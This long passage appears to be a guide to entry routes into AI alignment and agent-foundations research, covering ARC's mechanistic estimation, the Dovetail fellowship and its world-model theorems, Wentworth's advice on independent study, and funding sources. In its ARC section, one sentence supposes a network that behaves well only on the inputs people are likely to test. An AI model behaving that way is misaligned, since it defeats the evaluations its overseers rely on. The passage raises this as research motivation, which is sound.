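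ARC's researchers call an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. A researcher tries 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimate based on sampling would be about 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100 divided by 2³⁰, about one ten-millionth, unless there were a structural reason to expect 1 from other inputs too. This is sensible for a network that might behave well only on the inputs people are likely to test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

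### How likely ARC is to succeed

The 2026 result applies only to networks with random weights, and the method does not yet handle the kind of structure that training produces. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. Even the very small trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters, still lack a full explanation.

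David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that explaining anything interesting would require an account of how a network divides its limited capacity among the things it learns. He thought this was extremely hard and wrote that ARC did not know how to do it. According to a later reply, the plan has since become more concrete and no longer seems to need such an account. But Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and writes that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

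Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that all computational behaviour very likely has a good explanation, but he thinks it is less than 50% likely that finding one is practical for neural networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is no longer than a MATS extension, so a fellow could see the agenda change before finishing.

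### Working at ARC

Fellows work in ARC's office in Berkeley. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon, so ARC can offer more individual time than Demski does by default. They spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning what those researchers are doing. Most take on several projects, sometimes with different mentors.

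MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* asks for mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. Applicants must also be able to make progress without a formal problem statement and be open to joining ARC full-time by September 2027. A background in machine learning theory, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science is welcome, as is some experience running small experiments. As written, these requirements are less demanding than Kosoy's, which include original theorems. The six mentors' backgrounds range from set theory and number theory to statistical physics. None of the requirements mentions decision theory or other ideas from agent foundations, so a mathematician could apply without having spent years reading forum posts.

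Projects can be theoretical, philosophical or empirical. A theoretical project might look for a way to estimate a mathematical quantity as well as sampling does, and an empirical one might test ARC's algorithms. Winer thinks the search for new estimators is easy to divide among people from different fields, which makes it well suited to fellows who have a few months. Other parts of the agenda still require too much background.

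Publications that clearly came from ARC's MATS fellows are hard to find, but there is better evidence about its interns. Gabe Wu, a former intern, wrote his senior thesis on one family of estimators, and *Competing with sampling* was written by a researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022. A newcomer on another fellowship, FIG, wrote *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* for readers who want less mathematics, and ARC's Wilson Wu reviewed it.

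People outside ARC can also try the work before they apply. ARC and the website AIcrowd have set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest in which entrants try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. MATS likes to see written evidence of hard formal work, and a good entry with an explanation of why it works would be one way to provide it.

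## Dovetail, a small research group that pays beginners

Dovetail pays newcomers by the hour to learn agent foundations and start research in it. Fellows work from home for about ten weeks, in a group of roughly four to six, and meet two to five times a week. They must be ready for graduate-level mathematics, but they can be undergraduates and don't need to know anything about AI safety. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail with Alfred Harwood, built it up from a volunteer project.

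### From AI Safety Camp to a research group

According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, Altair dropped out of college twice and later took part in fellowships at MIRI and MATS. He has also worked at several companies. In 2024 he estimated that his mathematics was at the level of a second-year graduate student.

In early 2024, Altair led a project at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers join a research project for about three months, to find out whether he was suited to leading other people. The project was about the agent structure problem, which asks whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A common counterexample is an enormous lookup table that lists a good response to every situation, which would behave well without planning anything. The participants spent most of the three months learning the background and had little time left for research, though Altair thought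 the project still helped them.

The camp has been a good first step for some people. Harwood already had a physics PhD from University College London, on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, when he took part in January 2024 and became interested in agent foundations. By September 2025 he was recruiting fellows for Dovetail with Altair. Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, who wrote a paper on trust with Demski, also started at the camp. But these are all people who stayed in the field, and we can't tell from their cases how many others left. The camp also doesn't solve the problem of money, which is why Altair's next project was a paid one.

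### The first fellowship

In September 2024 Altair advertised for someone to do research with him for three months, at $25 an hour and 20 hours a week. He had $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. Altair reports in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that he received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow, probably Harwood, had worked with him since the camp and did not have to apply. The other early members were undergraduates at Harvard and the University of São Paulo, and a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London.

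Altair turned some applicants down because their research interests were too far from his, their mathematics was too weak, or they were too advanced for him to help. He also rejected people who clearly had no particular interest in agent foundations. He noticed that applicants either already belonged to the community around the subject or seemed to apply for anything to do with AI. Someone who had read the field's main texts and could explain why a question interested them would therefore have stood out.

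Three places for 14 applicants is a much better rate than the 5.7% at MATS, but a sample this small is a poor guide to later rounds.

By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. He had spent another $3,840 on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and a set of talks. The total comes to about $7,000 per fellow, not counting any pay for Altair. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned, so he had money left and extended the fellowship by about four months.

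### How long it takes to get up to speed

After the camp and the first fellowship, Altair concluded that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed. Dovetail's advertisements, both before and since, give about six weeks. The two estimates may describe different stages. According to the later advertisements, people need six weeks to see how the field's concepts relate to the research problems, and could easily need another six before they have anything to add. The number of hours also matters, since the first fellows averaged about 240 hours each over three months, which is equivalent to six weeks of full-time work.

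A fellow on a ten-week contract should expect to spend more than half of it learning, so Altair encourages newcomers to begin by writing an explainer. They have to read unfamiliar papers at the start of a project anyway, and writing about those papers shows them what they don't yet understand. He also thinks most research is badly explained, so explainers help other people. The first fellows wrote four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair admits that a good explainer takes a long time to write, which might otherwise be spent on new results.

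Several of the explainers listed in Dovetail's *Our Writings* are about world models, the information an agent has about how its surroundings work. One covers the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Suppose a heater keeps a room at a steady temperature by running high on cold days and low on mild ones. The room's temperature is then completely predictable, which means it has zero entropy. The theorem implies that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same conditions. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system. But a heater with two settings hardly has a model of the weather in the everyday sense, and people still argue about whether the theorem shows what Conant and Ashby claimed. In another post, Dovetail proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its surroundings, like a heater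 with an unreliable thermometer.

### Why there were no papers

The first fellowship led to no papers because, in Altair's view, it had not yet produced any results worth publishing. He had seen programmes of similar length lead to papers. Most of them involved experiments, where a team can train a small model, test a hypothesis in three months and publish even if the answer is a surprise. In others, the leader had enough existing research to hand out pieces of it, as a professor with a laboratory can. Çataltepe's work with Kosoy on string machines is an example.

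Altair also blamed himself. After three years of research he had not produced a result of his own, and he could not keep up with the technical side of four projects at once, even though he had proposed some of them. But funders had supported him, researchers had invited him to workshops, and several people had chosen to spend months in his groups. This did not reassure him much, because he had seen others repeatedly attract money and followers without, in his opinion, using either well.

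Some of the difficulty came from how he had organised the work. He let each fellow choose the project that interested them most, so all four worked on different things and could do little to help one another. He later thought some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to one another after a few weeks, because the weekly group meetings didn't go into enough detail for everyone to follow. Reading papers and textbooks together, which the fellows had started doing on their own, worked better.

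This account is less flattering than those most fellowships publish about themselves. It gives applicants a fair idea of Altair as a mentor, who offers a lot of time and broad experience but won't have a proof technique for every problem.

### Two rounds paid for by ARIA

The next two rounds received money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that has also funded Kosoy's CORAL. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, but doesn't give Dovetail's own budget.

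| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications closed | No fixed date | 15 September | 17 May |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, full-time | £62,400 a year, full-time (£30 an hour) |
| Length | Three months, extended | Ten weeks, up to a year for some | Ten weeks, ending by mid-August |
| Where applicants could live | Anywhere | Preferably the UK | UK only |
| Pay for a trial proposal | $200 | £200 | £200 |

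Dovetail's pay rose by almost three quarters between 2025 and 2026. It advertised £30 an hour for 2026, which would come to about £12,000 for ten weeks of full-time work. *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, still gives the lower figure of £36,000 a year, but an AI wrote that text and the number matches the previous year's advertisement. The group's funding also required applicants for 2026 to live in the UK and have the right to work there, which excluded most of the people who could have applied before.

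Candidates have a 20-minute conversation and then an hour-long interview, in which they and Dovetail come up with possible projects. They then spend six to ten hours writing a proposal, for which they receive the £200. In 2025, Dovetail also interviewed candidates about their proposals. Writing a proposal is a sensible test for this field, because a large part of the work is turning vague questions into definite ones. It also lets candidates find out whether they enjoy the work before they change their summer plans.

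Fellows mostly use probability and information theory, measure theory and the theory of dynamical systems, which describes how things change over time. They also use ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of such systems, and algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Fellows don't have to know all of these, but Dovetail asks for mathematical maturity and says the undergraduates it has met at this level had all gone well beyond their degree courses. In April the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice inviting people with strong mathematical research ability to apply, whatever their experience of AI safety.

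### Learning about a world from an agent's choices

In *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, the group suggested six projects, including an explainer, a comparison of utility functions with the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and an open problem about natural latents. Another was to adapt a theorem about world models that Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel had published that year. Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025, extended this theorem, and finished a preprint by 4 February 2026.

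The original theorem applies to agents that can carry out many goals in a world with finitely many states, where it is possible to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and arriving in another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0 is perfect. According to the theorem, anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves.

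Suppose an agent looks after the machine from the Iliad exercise. When the machine is broken, an ordinary repair has a probability P of getting it to work the next day. An outsider who wants to know P gives the agent a goal, which is to either raise a red flag now and have at most 30 of the next 100 repairs succeed, or raise a blue flag now and have more than 30 succeed. The agent cannot change the odds of a repair, so it picks the likelier outcome. If P is 0.5, it raises the blue flag. With 70 in place of 30, it raises the red one. The outsider can try every number from 0 to 100 and see where the agent switches flags. When P is 0.5, a perfect agent switches at 50, which gives the outsider an estimate of 50 out of 100, or 0.5.

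The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The goal with 100 repairs has a depth of 201, because it has one step for the flag and two for each repair (ordering it and seeing the outcome). For P = 0.5 and δ = 0 the bound is therefore

√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200 ) = √0.0025 = 0.05

This is easy to explain for a perfect agent, which changes flags at the median number of successes. The actual number is about as likely to be above the median as below it. In any distribution, the median is at most one standard deviation from the mean. Here the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the estimate is off by at most 5 out of 100, or 0.05.

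If the agent is imperfect, with δ = 0.2, the bound rises only to about 0.056. But to reduce the error to 0.01, the outsider would need goals with 2,500 repairs and an agent that is good at all goals of that depth. At a depth of 1 the formula gives no bound, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that can manage only a single step.

### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

Richens and his colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees which state the world is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

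An agent that chooses at random might sometimes raise the red flag and sometimes the blue one. With δ = 0.2, it can favour either flag when the two outcomes are about equally likely. But once one outcome has a probability above 62.5%, the agent has to raise the matching flag more than half the time, or its chance of success falls below 80% of the best possible. The outsider can therefore look for the point where the agent's favourite flag changes. This estimate is less precise than for a perfect agent. For 100 repairs and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.087 with δ = 0.2, compared with 0.073 for a perfect agent.

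Cifuentes has to assume that δ is less than one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose its flag would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about P.

In his second extension, the theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the world, or even nothing. An agent that cannot tell whether the machine is broken can act at random, and with unlimited time it will eventually order 100 repairs of a broken machine. No strategy does better, since the success of a repair depends only on P. The agent needs to know P only when it chooses a flag.

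Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it is possible because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing would not need to know P. He also warns that the result might fail if agents had to be quick, because acting at random can take a very long time. The theorem is much weaker evidence about a robot that sees poorly and must act quickly than its title might suggest.

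### Simpler goals

Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals that the agent has to be good at. In the theorem's language, the goal "at most 50 of the next 100 repairs succeed" is a list of every order in which this could happen, about 7 × 10²⁹ sequences. His new goals each have only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures.

Suppose P is 0.3. A perfect agent choosing between one success and three failures in a row compares 0.3 with 0.7³, or 0.343, and chooses the failures. The outsider learns that P is less than (1 − P)³, so P must be below 0.318. When the choice is between one success and four failures, the agent compares 0.3 with 0.240 and chooses the success, so P must be above 0.276. If it then prefers two successes in a row to seven failures, P must be above 0.295, and three questions have placed P between 0.295 and 0.318.

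As runs get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n. When n grows from 100 to 10,000, log n / n becomes 50 times smaller, while 1/√n becomes only 10 times smaller. Cifuentes proves the faster rate for agents that do not choose at random, so this result does not replace his earlier ones.

Dovetail had asked for a "more plausible set of goals", and it is debatable whether these qualify. They are far fewer and easier to write down. But when P is 0.5, a run of 100 successes has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, and a real agent would never have had a reason to learn to compare such rare events.

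The theorem shows that an agent contains a world model only in the sense that someone else could reconstruct the probabilities from its choices. It doesn't show that the agent stores them in a separate part or uses them to plan, so anyone who wanted to find a world model inside a neural network would still have to search for it. The theorem would also apply to the enormous lookup table from Altair's camp project, if the table's entries were good enough.

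### How much of a beginner Cifuentes was

Three months is the time Altair thinks people need just to get up to speed, so a preprint with three new theorems in the same time looks remarkable. But Cifuentes was new to agent foundations and almost certainly not to research. dblp's *Santiago Cifuentes*, a record in a computer science bibliography, lists at least eight papers between 2021 and 2025 that are probably his, on subjects such as computational complexity, databases and quantum computing. (Some older papers on robots under the same name look like somebody else's.)

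Cifuentes's training shows in the preprint. It counts how fast the number of goals grows and then finds a smaller set that is still sufficient, which is a typical move in complexity theory. The bound for agents that choose at random depends on a standard inequality about how far a random quantity deviates from its mean. Cifuentes also compares these agents to randomised tests for prime numbers, which require less number theory than the best-known method without randomness.

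In other work, Cifuentes also examined how much of a theorem about deterministic behaviour still holds when randomness is allowed. *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products* (Bienvenu, Cifuentes and Gimbert, 2026) studies a gambler with limited memory who bets on a sequence in which all blocks of symbols of the same length are equally common. An older theorem shows that no deterministic strategy with limited memory can win unlimited amounts against such a sequence. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that tossing coins doesn't help, because the gambler's expected capital still settles at a finite value.

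The project suited a short fellowship because Cifuentes could start from a published theorem and didn't need to know decision theory, tiling or most of the field's other ideas. He writes that his proof for random agents follows the same strategy as the original proof. A newcomer with research experience in a neighbouring subject could look for a similar problem, where one precise result depends on assumptions they can weaken using methods from their own field.

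### The other fellows of that winter

The rest of the group produced a mixture of work similar to that of Altair's first fellowship. Fellows gave public talks at the end, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* announces five of them for January and February 2026. Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, introduced computational mechanics, which studies how much of a process's past one needs to remember to predict its future. He had spent the fellowship writing an explainer on the subject and hoped to use computational mechanics later to say when one process models another.

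Margot Stakenborg, who had studied theoretical physics and its philosophy, spoke about the different meanings of "world model" and planned a series of posts on them. Guillermo Martin's subject was the reward hypothesis, roughly the claim that a reward signal can express any goal. He was writing a digest of the main results connecting preferences, expected utility and reward, similar to the literature review on Dovetail's list. Winter Cross gave a talk called "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", whose title suggests a result on the agent structure problem. Another fellow, Vardhan, wrote a short report on which agents a machine with finitely many states can describe.

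Dovetail fellows only have to commit to a write-up of some kind, so an undergraduate who writes a good explainer in ten weeks has met the requirement. Most people coming from a degree course can realistically do this. Harwood remains the clearest example of someone who reached a longer-term position this way, and he had a PhD before he started.

ARIA's funding had an end date, so fellows in the 2026 round had to finish by mid-August. Dovetail promised extensions only if it could pay for them. Before preparing a proposal for another round, applicants should ask what funding the group has now and whether they would still have to live in the UK.

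## Independent study on a grant

Someone who studies agent foundations alone on a personal grant can choose their topic, their reading and where they live. The grant pays for a few months, and they have to find everything else they need on their own, including any mentor. John Wentworth, the main researcher on natural abstractions, took this route after leaving a data science job. In 2021 he wrote two long posts of advice for people who wanted to do the same.

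### Finding a question and writing about it

When Wentworth (2021) wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He uses "independent" to mean that researchers draw up their own agenda as well as being self-employed, which is nearly the opposite of working on Kosoy's set projects. He thinks working independently suits a field where nobody has yet found the right way to frame the problems, since someone with no stake in the existing programmes is freer to look for one.

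Wentworth recommends finding a research question with a test from Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at lunch at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. A newcomer to agent foundations should be able to say what the field's most important problems are and how they intend to solve them. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake is having no idea what stands in the way of alignment or how one's work would help. He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer both questions clearly got funding.

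Wentworth also advises newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack. They don't have to be the best at any one subject if few people know the same combination of subjects. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns that if an idea needs only programming, a little machine learning and the blogs that everyone in the field reads, somebody has probably had it already. A reader asked whether this meant studying geology, which few alignment researchers know, instead of economics, which seems more useful. Wentworth replied that people who study whatever their problem seems to need usually end up with different enough knowledge.

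The next step is to write in public. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, told Wentworth that successful applicants usually had one of three things: an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Good applications were rare and newcomers seldom have references, so Wentworth expects most to rely on their writing. He suggests explaining why the problem seems central and what success would look like, giving an example before each general statement. Experienced researchers ignore most posts, but he says they are much more likely to comment if the writer asks them directly.

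After all this, the application itself took Wentworth about a day. Habryka wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him about their plans.

### What to study

Wentworth's other post, the *Study Guide* (2021), covers more than most science degrees. He favors breadth mainly because a first encounter with a subject is the most useful. It shows a student what questions the subject can answer and which tools to look up later, while further courses add less and less. He also argues that alignment researchers would already have solved their problems if their current tools were enough, so the missing tools probably have to come from other fields.

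| Subjects | Wentworth's reasons |
|---|---|
| Programming, data structures, algorithms | To recognise which computations are easy and which are hard |
| Calculus, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, convex optimisation | To model almost any system, at least in principle |
| Bayesian probability, causality, information theory | To turn intuitions about the world into mathematics |
| Economics and game theory | To have mathematical models of agents and of how they bargain |
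| Biology and control theory | To study evolved and engineered systems that behave like agents |
| Chaos theory and statistical mechanics | To understand abstraction, and to see probability from another side |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | To see how current systems work inside, by building them from scratch |

A student can practise using tools outside the fields they came from by keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. For anyone who wants to start on agency itself, Wentworth suggests the problem of using a full description of an *E. coli* bacterium's chemistry to calculate what the bacterium believes and wants.

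He also sets an exercise in which several economists walk into a bar, each with a basket of goods and a utility function, and the student has to work out who leaves with what. Suppose Ann brings 12 apples and likes to spend two thirds of her wealth on apples and the rest on bananas. Bob brings 12 bananas and spends equally on both fruits. Let an apple cost 1 and a banana cost p. Ann's wealth is 12, so she wants 8 apples. Bob's wealth is 12p, so he wants 6p apples. There are only 12 apples, so

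8 + 6p = 12

and p is 2/3. At this price Ann leaves with 8 apples and 6 bananas, and Bob with 4 apples and 6 bananas. The general version, with any number of people and goods, is much harder, and Wentworth recommends a course in convex optimisation first. He includes economics because he thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve something like a market. A single person, for example, might behave like a collection of smaller agents that trade with one another.

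He spent five or six years learning most of this material, starting in high school. He says that nobody needs all of it and that each subject helps on its own. One commenter still thought the list was too long for anyone to cover in a reasonable time, and advised readers to find an established mentor and trust that person's advice on what to learn. This is sensible, but people often study alone because they couldn't find a mentor.

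Readers also disagreed with Wentworth about pure mathematics. He wants students to be comfortable with proofs, but tells them to skip the usual introductory courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology and pick up the useful parts elsewhere. One commenter considered these subjects the foundation of all higher mathematics, and another had found abstract algebra very useful for understanding symmetry. A third recommended studying one or two small topics in extreme depth, because some changes of perspective come only that way. Wentworth admitted that he had forgotten to list a textbook by Li and Vitányi on algorithmic information theory, which he had read early on.

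As Wentworth says, the guide suits the kind of research he does, and a newcomer who prefers another programme might need a different guide. Someone in the comments asked about learning theory, the basis of Kosoy's whole agenda. Wentworth apparently replied that, as far as he knew, learning theory had never produced a practically useful result.

At least two people have used the guide and written about it. *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022) covers textbooks on set theory, linear algebra and probability, and partly follows Wentworth's plan. This is probably the same Udell who later helped write the Iliad course materials. Another reader reported four years later that they had studied the subjects in the guide, enjoyed them and found them very useful for modelling the world, but did not yet know whether this would help to improve the world.

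### A coin and its natural latent

Wentworth's own research, much of it with David Lorell, relies on natural latents, the hidden variables that Iliad's students also study. If the observations come in two parts, A and B, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

1. It makes the parts independent of each other: P(A, B | Λ) = P(A | Λ) × P(B | Λ).
2. Each part alone reveals it, so anyone who sees only A, or only B, can work out Λ.

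Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. A is the first 1,000 tosses and B is the second 1,000. If A contains 700 heads, an observer will expect about 700 heads in B too, so the halves are not independent. But an observer who already knows that the chance of heads is 0.7 expects 700 heads in B whatever happened in A. The bias therefore meets the first condition.

It also comes close to meeting the second, because the share of heads in either half is a good estimate of the bias. For a chance of heads p, the standard error of this estimate is

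√( p(1 − p) / 1,000 )

which is largest for a fair coin, where it is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. An observer of A and an observer of B will therefore get nearly the same answer. With 200,000 tosses the standard error would be about 0.16 points, so the bias becomes a better natural latent as the number of tosses grows.

Other facts about the coin meet only one of the conditions. Whether the coin favours heads can usually be worked out from either half, but knowing this does not make the halves independent, since 600 heads in A would still suggest about 600 in B. Knowing the complete record of A does make them independent, because A then has nothing more to add. But the order of heads and tails in A can't be worked out from B.

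Natural latents matter because two minds that use them have to agree. Suppose Alice describes the tosses with a latent that meets the first condition, Bob uses one that meets the second, and both assign the same probabilities to the tosses. Given the value of Alice's latent, A and B are independent. Bob can work out his latent from either half, so both halves must give the same answer. If two answers were possible for a given value of Alice's latent, A could sometimes imply one while B implied the other, because A and B are independent. Alice's latent therefore determines Bob's. If both latents meet both conditions, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept even if they name it differently.

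If Bob is an AI and Alice a person, this would give researchers a way to translate between their concepts. But the argument applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. It also doesn't show that a natural latent exists. With only two tosses of the coin, one in each half, no variable meets both conditions. Researchers would need experiments as well as proofs to find out how much of the real world resembles the 2,000 tosses.

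A newcomer can follow this theory with a knowledge of probability, information theory and the diagrams that show which variables depend on which. Wentworth's wider work also uses linear algebra and chaos theory. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with a free transcript, is a longer introduction. It begins with agency in *E. coli* and financial markets, then moves on to abstraction. It is unclear whether Wentworth or Lorell mentored anyone in 2025 or 2026, so a newcomer who wants their supervision would have to ask them.

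### How two people got their first grant

By the time Wentworth left his job in late 2018, he had written a good deal on LessWrong and researched some problems about agency. He tried several things over the next year before settling on alignment, and received his first grant in late 2019. He has received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. His later work on abstraction became one of the field's main programmes, so his grants look like a success for the fund. He thought that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted could be ready to apply for a grant within a few months.

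A commenter called Steve, whose story Wentworth recommends to readers, took longer and risked less. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children. He began by preparing a talk for beginners because he found it easier to study with a purpose. Then he blogged about original ideas that turned out to be bad, and moved on to different ones. After about a year of writing about the new ideas, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him. The fund told him exactly what was missing, but he had too little time to add it quickly. Somebody passed his application on, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. He kept his job until he had the new income.

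Steve had never aimed for a major contribution. At first he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He told readers with similar doubts not to let Wentworth scare them off.

Both men wrote for a long time before anyone paid them. Altair had also spent years in the field before receiving $60,000 from the same fund. These three cases are a poor guide to an applicant's chances because people who gave up rarely write about it. One reviewer of Wentworth's advice thought it seemed right but wanted to hear from somebody who had entered the field by following it.

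### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2021 Wentworth called the Long-Term Future Fund, which usually answered him within about a month, the best grantmaker for this kind of work. In an early call for applications, the fund invited requests for roughly $10,000 to $100,000. One of its examples was a few months' research on an open alignment problem, resulting in a few blog posts. The fund later published a list of fictionalised borderline applications, which begins with a six-month stipend for continuing independent research.

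EA Funds, which ran the fund, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, or a little under six months of Wentworth's 2021 earnings. An AI-written summary on Longterm Wiki gives a median grant of $25,000, a 2023 acceptance rate of 19.3% and a target of 21 days for decisions. The summary puts the fund's total at only $20 million, so its other figures may be wrong too.

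The fund is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its managers decided to step back because other funders had entered the field and the managers had other projects they thought were more valuable. The charity that housed the fund also found some grants legally complicated, including those to individuals. Of the roughly $3.7 million left, the managers planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applications and similar projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and to give the remaining $0.9 million to a successor.

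The old fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time, but warns of slow replies in the first few months. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and lists technical AI safety among its main interests. At the old fund's average grant size, its starting money of about $1 million would pay for only two dozen grants. EA Funds also argues that the field already has many ways to train people and too few ways to start new organisations. So someone who wants six months to study decision theory is not the applicant the fund most hopes to attract, though its rules don't exclude them.

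### Where else an individual can apply

Lightcone Commons is much larger. Habryka's organisation runs it, and donors can use it to share the cost of grants and rely on the judgement of paid evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for the first round, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he expected it to distribute about $20 million. The organisers have since made the funding decisions for that round and plan to hold another roughly every three months.

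Individuals from any country can apply through Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, but sending money to Russia or India is almost impossible for the platform. Applicants describe their work, how they would use the money and who is involved, and add some practical details. They can edit the application after submitting it. Lightcone Commons also considers projects from Manifund and other sites, so its evaluators may see an application made elsewhere.

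Smaller grants are available on Manifund, where AFFINE and Kosoy have also asked for money. In summer 2026 a new group called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million there in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Individuals and people changing careers were welcome to apply, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page. One of the three reviewers was Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. Applicants could expect a decision about two weeks after the priority deadline of 13 July, and grantees had to publish a progress report every quarter.

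Government money is harder for an individual to get. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for fields including game theory and computational complexity. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. It is unclear whether someone without an institution can apply, and even the smallest of these grants is more than most beginners need. ARIA, the other British funder in this field, has paid newcomers indirectly through Dovetail.

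How quickly a funder decides can matter as much as the size of the grant. The Manifund post *find funding fast* notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide and others only days. Someone on a six-month grant whose funder takes three months would have to apply for a renewal halfway through, with little work to show.

They may also find that funding is no longer available. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted put the chance above 10%. Chen suspects that many safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could reduce grants across the whole field. For now, though, EA Funds expects a sharp rise in donations from people who have grown rich through AI.

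### Working alone

Someone working alone may not find out for months that they have misunderstood a proof, while a fellow at MATS or Dovetail will probably hear about it within a week. In the comments on Wentworth's advice on independent research, one reader argued that research takes longer without supervision because good intuitions are slow to develop, and recommended staying in a university and finding a supervisor who works on something related and is happy for the student to study safety. Another commenter, a seventh-year PhD student, had found only the first couple of years of a doctorate useful as preparation, and was still writing a thesis that would probably never apply to alignment. Wentworth agreed that much of the relevant material is taught only in graduate school, but did not agree that students need to finish the degree.

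Public writing is not a reliable source of feedback either. A 50-year-old independent researcher warned that LessWrong may look open to every new idea, but many of its readers care mainly about their own problems and ways of working, so a good idea might get no reply. He advised newcomers not to tie their self-worth to the forum. Asking particular people for comments helps, as Wentworth suggests, and so does joining an existing group. Demski's weekly meetings are free, and people who ask to attend can keep working on their own topics.

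Some grants include a place to work alongside other people. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines funding with office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and had a deadline of 31 October 2026. It prioritises projects that put AI at the centre of their work and people who will be there in person, so a theorist who works mainly with pen and paper may not be an obvious choice.

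Independent researchers also have to deal with paperwork. A researcher in France had a nonprofit receive his grants and handle the taxes. This gave him an employment contract, which he said made it easier to rent a flat or get a loan than if he were self-employed. Lightcone Commons offers a similar service to individuals whose work counts as charitable.

Nobody can tell an independent researcher to drop a question because it doesn't fit a mentor's agenda or won't produce a paper in ten weeks. This freedom is most useful to someone who already has an unusual idea and the mathematics to pursue it. A beginner with neither will probably learn faster on one of the other routes. Even experienced people may have poor odds of success. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* begins with a warning to them that the work is very hard and that they shouldn't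 necessarily attempt it.

People can partly gauge their chances before they give up an income. The 50-year-old researcher suggested that they skim several research agendas and ask which looks most promising and which they could contribute to. He thought that someone who sees no difference between the agendas is probably not suited to working alone, because independent researchers have to rely on such judgements every day.

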